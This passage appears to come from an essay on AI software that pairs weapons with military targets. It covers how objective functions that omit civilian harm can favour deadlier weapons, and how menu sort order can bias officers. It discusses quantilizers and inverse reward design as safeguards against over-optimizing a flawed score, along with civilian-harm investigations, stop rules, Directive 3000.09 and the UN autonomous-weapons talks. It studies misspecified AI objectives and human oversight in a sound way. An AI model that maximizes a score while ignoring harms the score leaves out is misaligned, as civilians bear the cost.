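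Letting a person choose from a menu also does not correct the target values used to build it. In the first menu, every option except holding fire meant shooting at decoys. Two of the five aircraft were decoys that never attacked, but they had the highest threat values at that moment, and the other three were out of range.

In *A tri-objective, dynamic weapon assignment model for surface-based air defence*, Lötter and van Vuuren (2016) later added the goal of keeping weapons able to fire again and scheduled the shots over time. They adapted a model for routing delivery vehicles, which resembles the courier problem that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare allocation to. Each extra goal tends to lengthen the list of options, and an officer with two minutes can't read 200 of them, so someone has to decide which few to show and in what order.

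How the screen sorts options, and which one it preselects, can bring back the bias the menu was meant to avoid. If it sorts by kill probability and preselects the top option, a hurried officer will often accept the most destructive one. Sorting by expected harm would put a different weapon first. A force could measure this effect in exercises by showing the same options in random order. If officers still mostly choose the top option, then in normal use the designer's sort order largely determines which weapon they choose.

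### Searching less hard, or doubting the score

A force that distrusts the program's objective can also have the program rely on it less. One way is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting the first option that is good enough. A program that accepts any kill probability of at least 0.8 would choose L or S, whichever it examined first. This reduces optimization pressure but does not favour the safer weapon.

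Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a more careful method in 2016, which she called a quantilizer. It starts from a set of choices that people trust, such as the weapons that experienced planners would pick, weighted by how often they would pick them. It ranks these by score, keeps the top fraction q, and chooses from that fraction at random. No option is more than 1/q times as likely to be chosen as it would be by the planners. The expected amount of any harm that the score omits is therefore at most 1/q times what the planners would have caused.

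Suppose planners would use S on 90 percent of such targets and L on 10 percent, which gives 0.85 expected deaths per target. If q is 0.5, the top half consists of the 10 percent of choices that were L and another 40 percent that were S. The quantilizer then picks L a fifth of the time, which gives 1.2 expected deaths per target, compared with four for a maximizer, which always picks L. The guarantee only limits expected deaths to 1.7. If q is 0.1, only L remains, so the quantilizer always picks it, as the maximizer does.

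Quantilizers make the most sense when a search might find a strange action that no person would consider. Pairing programs choose among ordinary weapons, so this risk is smaller. The method also copies the planners' habits, including those they acquired under a high casualty threshold. And a commander with a duty to take feasible precautions would struggle to justify using L by saying that a random draw had selected it.

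Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed inverse reward design in 2017. The method treats the written objective as evidence about what its designers wanted in the situations they had in mind. In their example, designers write a score for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, but the robot later encounters lava, which they never considered. Their score is consistent with lava being either harmless or disastrous, so the robot plans for the bad possibilities and goes around it.

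A pairing objective for launchers in open country might omit civilians because its designers did not care about them, or because there were none nearby. Suppose the program is then given a launcher in a town, and it gives equal weight to a penalty of zero and a penalty of one point per civilian death. L then averages 7 points and S averages 7.75, so the program picks S. The program could also refer the target to a person.

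The method can only allow for uncertainty about things that appear in the data. If the record lists a school as a barracks, nothing in the data marks the target as unfamiliar. But in a war fought mostly in cities, the program might treat nearly every target as unfamiliar and send officers hundreds of queries a day. Nobody seems to have published a test of quantilizers or inverse reward design on weapon-target assignment, so it is hard to say how serious these problems would be.

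### Fresh records and findings from past strikes

Some repairs improve the objective's inputs without changing the objective itself. An expiry date on target data, as suggested earlier, would address the fault that mattered most in Minab.

Checking 13,000 targets every 30 days would mean about 433 checks a day. At two hours each, that would occupy about 72 people on 12-hour shifts. Staff under that pressure might renew records without examining them, and reviewers did look at the Minab building several times without correcting its entry. The rule would be stronger if each renewal required a new image or a second source.

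A force can also use investigations of past strikes to correct its forecasts. If its collateral damage estimates for one weapon average two deaths and investigators find an average of three, it can multiply future estimates by 1.5. But poor investigations can make the forecasts worse. If the true average is three and investigators miss half of the deaths, they will report an average of 1.5 deaths, and the force will lower its estimates by a quarter when it should have raised them by half.

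Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin launched the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme in 2022, partly to improve investigations. His plan included the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, shared data on civilian harm, and measures against misidentifying targets. His successor, Pete Hegseth, began cutting the programme in 2025, and US Africa Command stopped sharing its civilian-harm assessments the same year. The US military was therefore losing its means of correcting these estimates while the use of Maven was growing.

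Brian Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, proposes a stronger form of feedback. Some software companies give each service an "error budget" and stop releasing new versions once failures exceed it. Hudson's rule would require suspending an AI targeting system in comparable missions after credible evidence of grave civilian harm. An independent review and a public explanation of the system's role would follow. In March 2026, while it was still investigating the Minab strike, the Pentagon instead made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding.

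A stop rule gives a force a reason not to look for evidence of harm, because the force would lose its software if it found any. Accepting outside evidence, such as the names that Airwars collected in Minab, would make the rule harder to avoid. Suspension might also do little good if the staff went back to working by hand from the same outdated records. The independent review is probably the more valuable part of the proposal, because it could show whether the software, the records or the commander's haste caused the harm.

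### Whether weapons rules reach software that recommends

Additional Protocol I requires states to review whether new weapons, means or methods of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A reviewer could ask to see a pairing program's objective function and test it on cases like L and S. It is less clear that states must review such a program, because it is not a weapon. They could treat it as part of a method of warfare and review it, or review only the weapons it recommends.

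A single review would also go out of date quickly. An officer could lower the weight given to a civilian death in a settings menu, without changing the code, and that can switch the program from S back to L. A review would have to cover such settings, or at least the range within which officers may change them.

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, describes the January 2023 version as the first major update. The directive mainly covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and it requires senior officials to review some of them before development and again before fielding.

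That review has been a weak check. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that certain officials can waive it, for instance in cases of "urgent military need". It also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. This may only mean that the Pentagon had few weapons of the relevant kind. Either way, a program that ranks options for an officer appears to fall outside the directive's main requirements.

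In June 2026, President Trump gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that (White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*). The order calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command. Software that recommends the wrong weapon would still meet that condition if it sent the recommendation to the right officer. Tan (2026) finds no agreement on the definitions and argues for updating them in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. But even with clear definitions, an updated directive that still covered only weapons would leave out Maven's recommendations.

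According to Hudson, the House Armed Services Committee's defense bill for 2027 would have the Pentagon extend its AI policy to systems that support or materially influence weaponeering, target development and engagement recommendations. This would cover weapon-target pairing by name, or nearly so. A Senate panel has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Under the House wording, officials would still have to decide when software "materially influences" a decision. A program that sorts a list of weapons probably does, although its maker could describe it as only a display.

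International talks have so far focused on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for them. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) presents the same outcome as a failure to make any firm commitment, which also seems fair.

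The UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) already has a provisional draft, *Rolling text* (2025). It defines such a system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Software that only recommends a pairing does not fit this definition. The new talks could widen it, but nothing in the draft suggests they will.

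Several of the draft's measures would still suit software that only makes recommendations. Under the draft, states should review changes that significantly affect how a system selects and engages targets, provide understandable interfaces, and take steps against automation bias. Countering automation bias matters at least as much for an officer who approves recommendations all day as for one who launches an autonomous weapon.

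The boundary also depends on how a force uses its software. Under the draft, a system still counts as autonomous if a person has only set the target parameters. If an officer approves each launcher before a program pairs it with a weapon, the system would probably fall outside the definition. If the officer instead approves "launchers in this valley until noon" and the system finds them, pairs them with weapons and fires, it would fall inside. The pairing program could use the same objective function in both cases, with the same missing term for civilian harm, but the draft's safeguards would apply only in the second.
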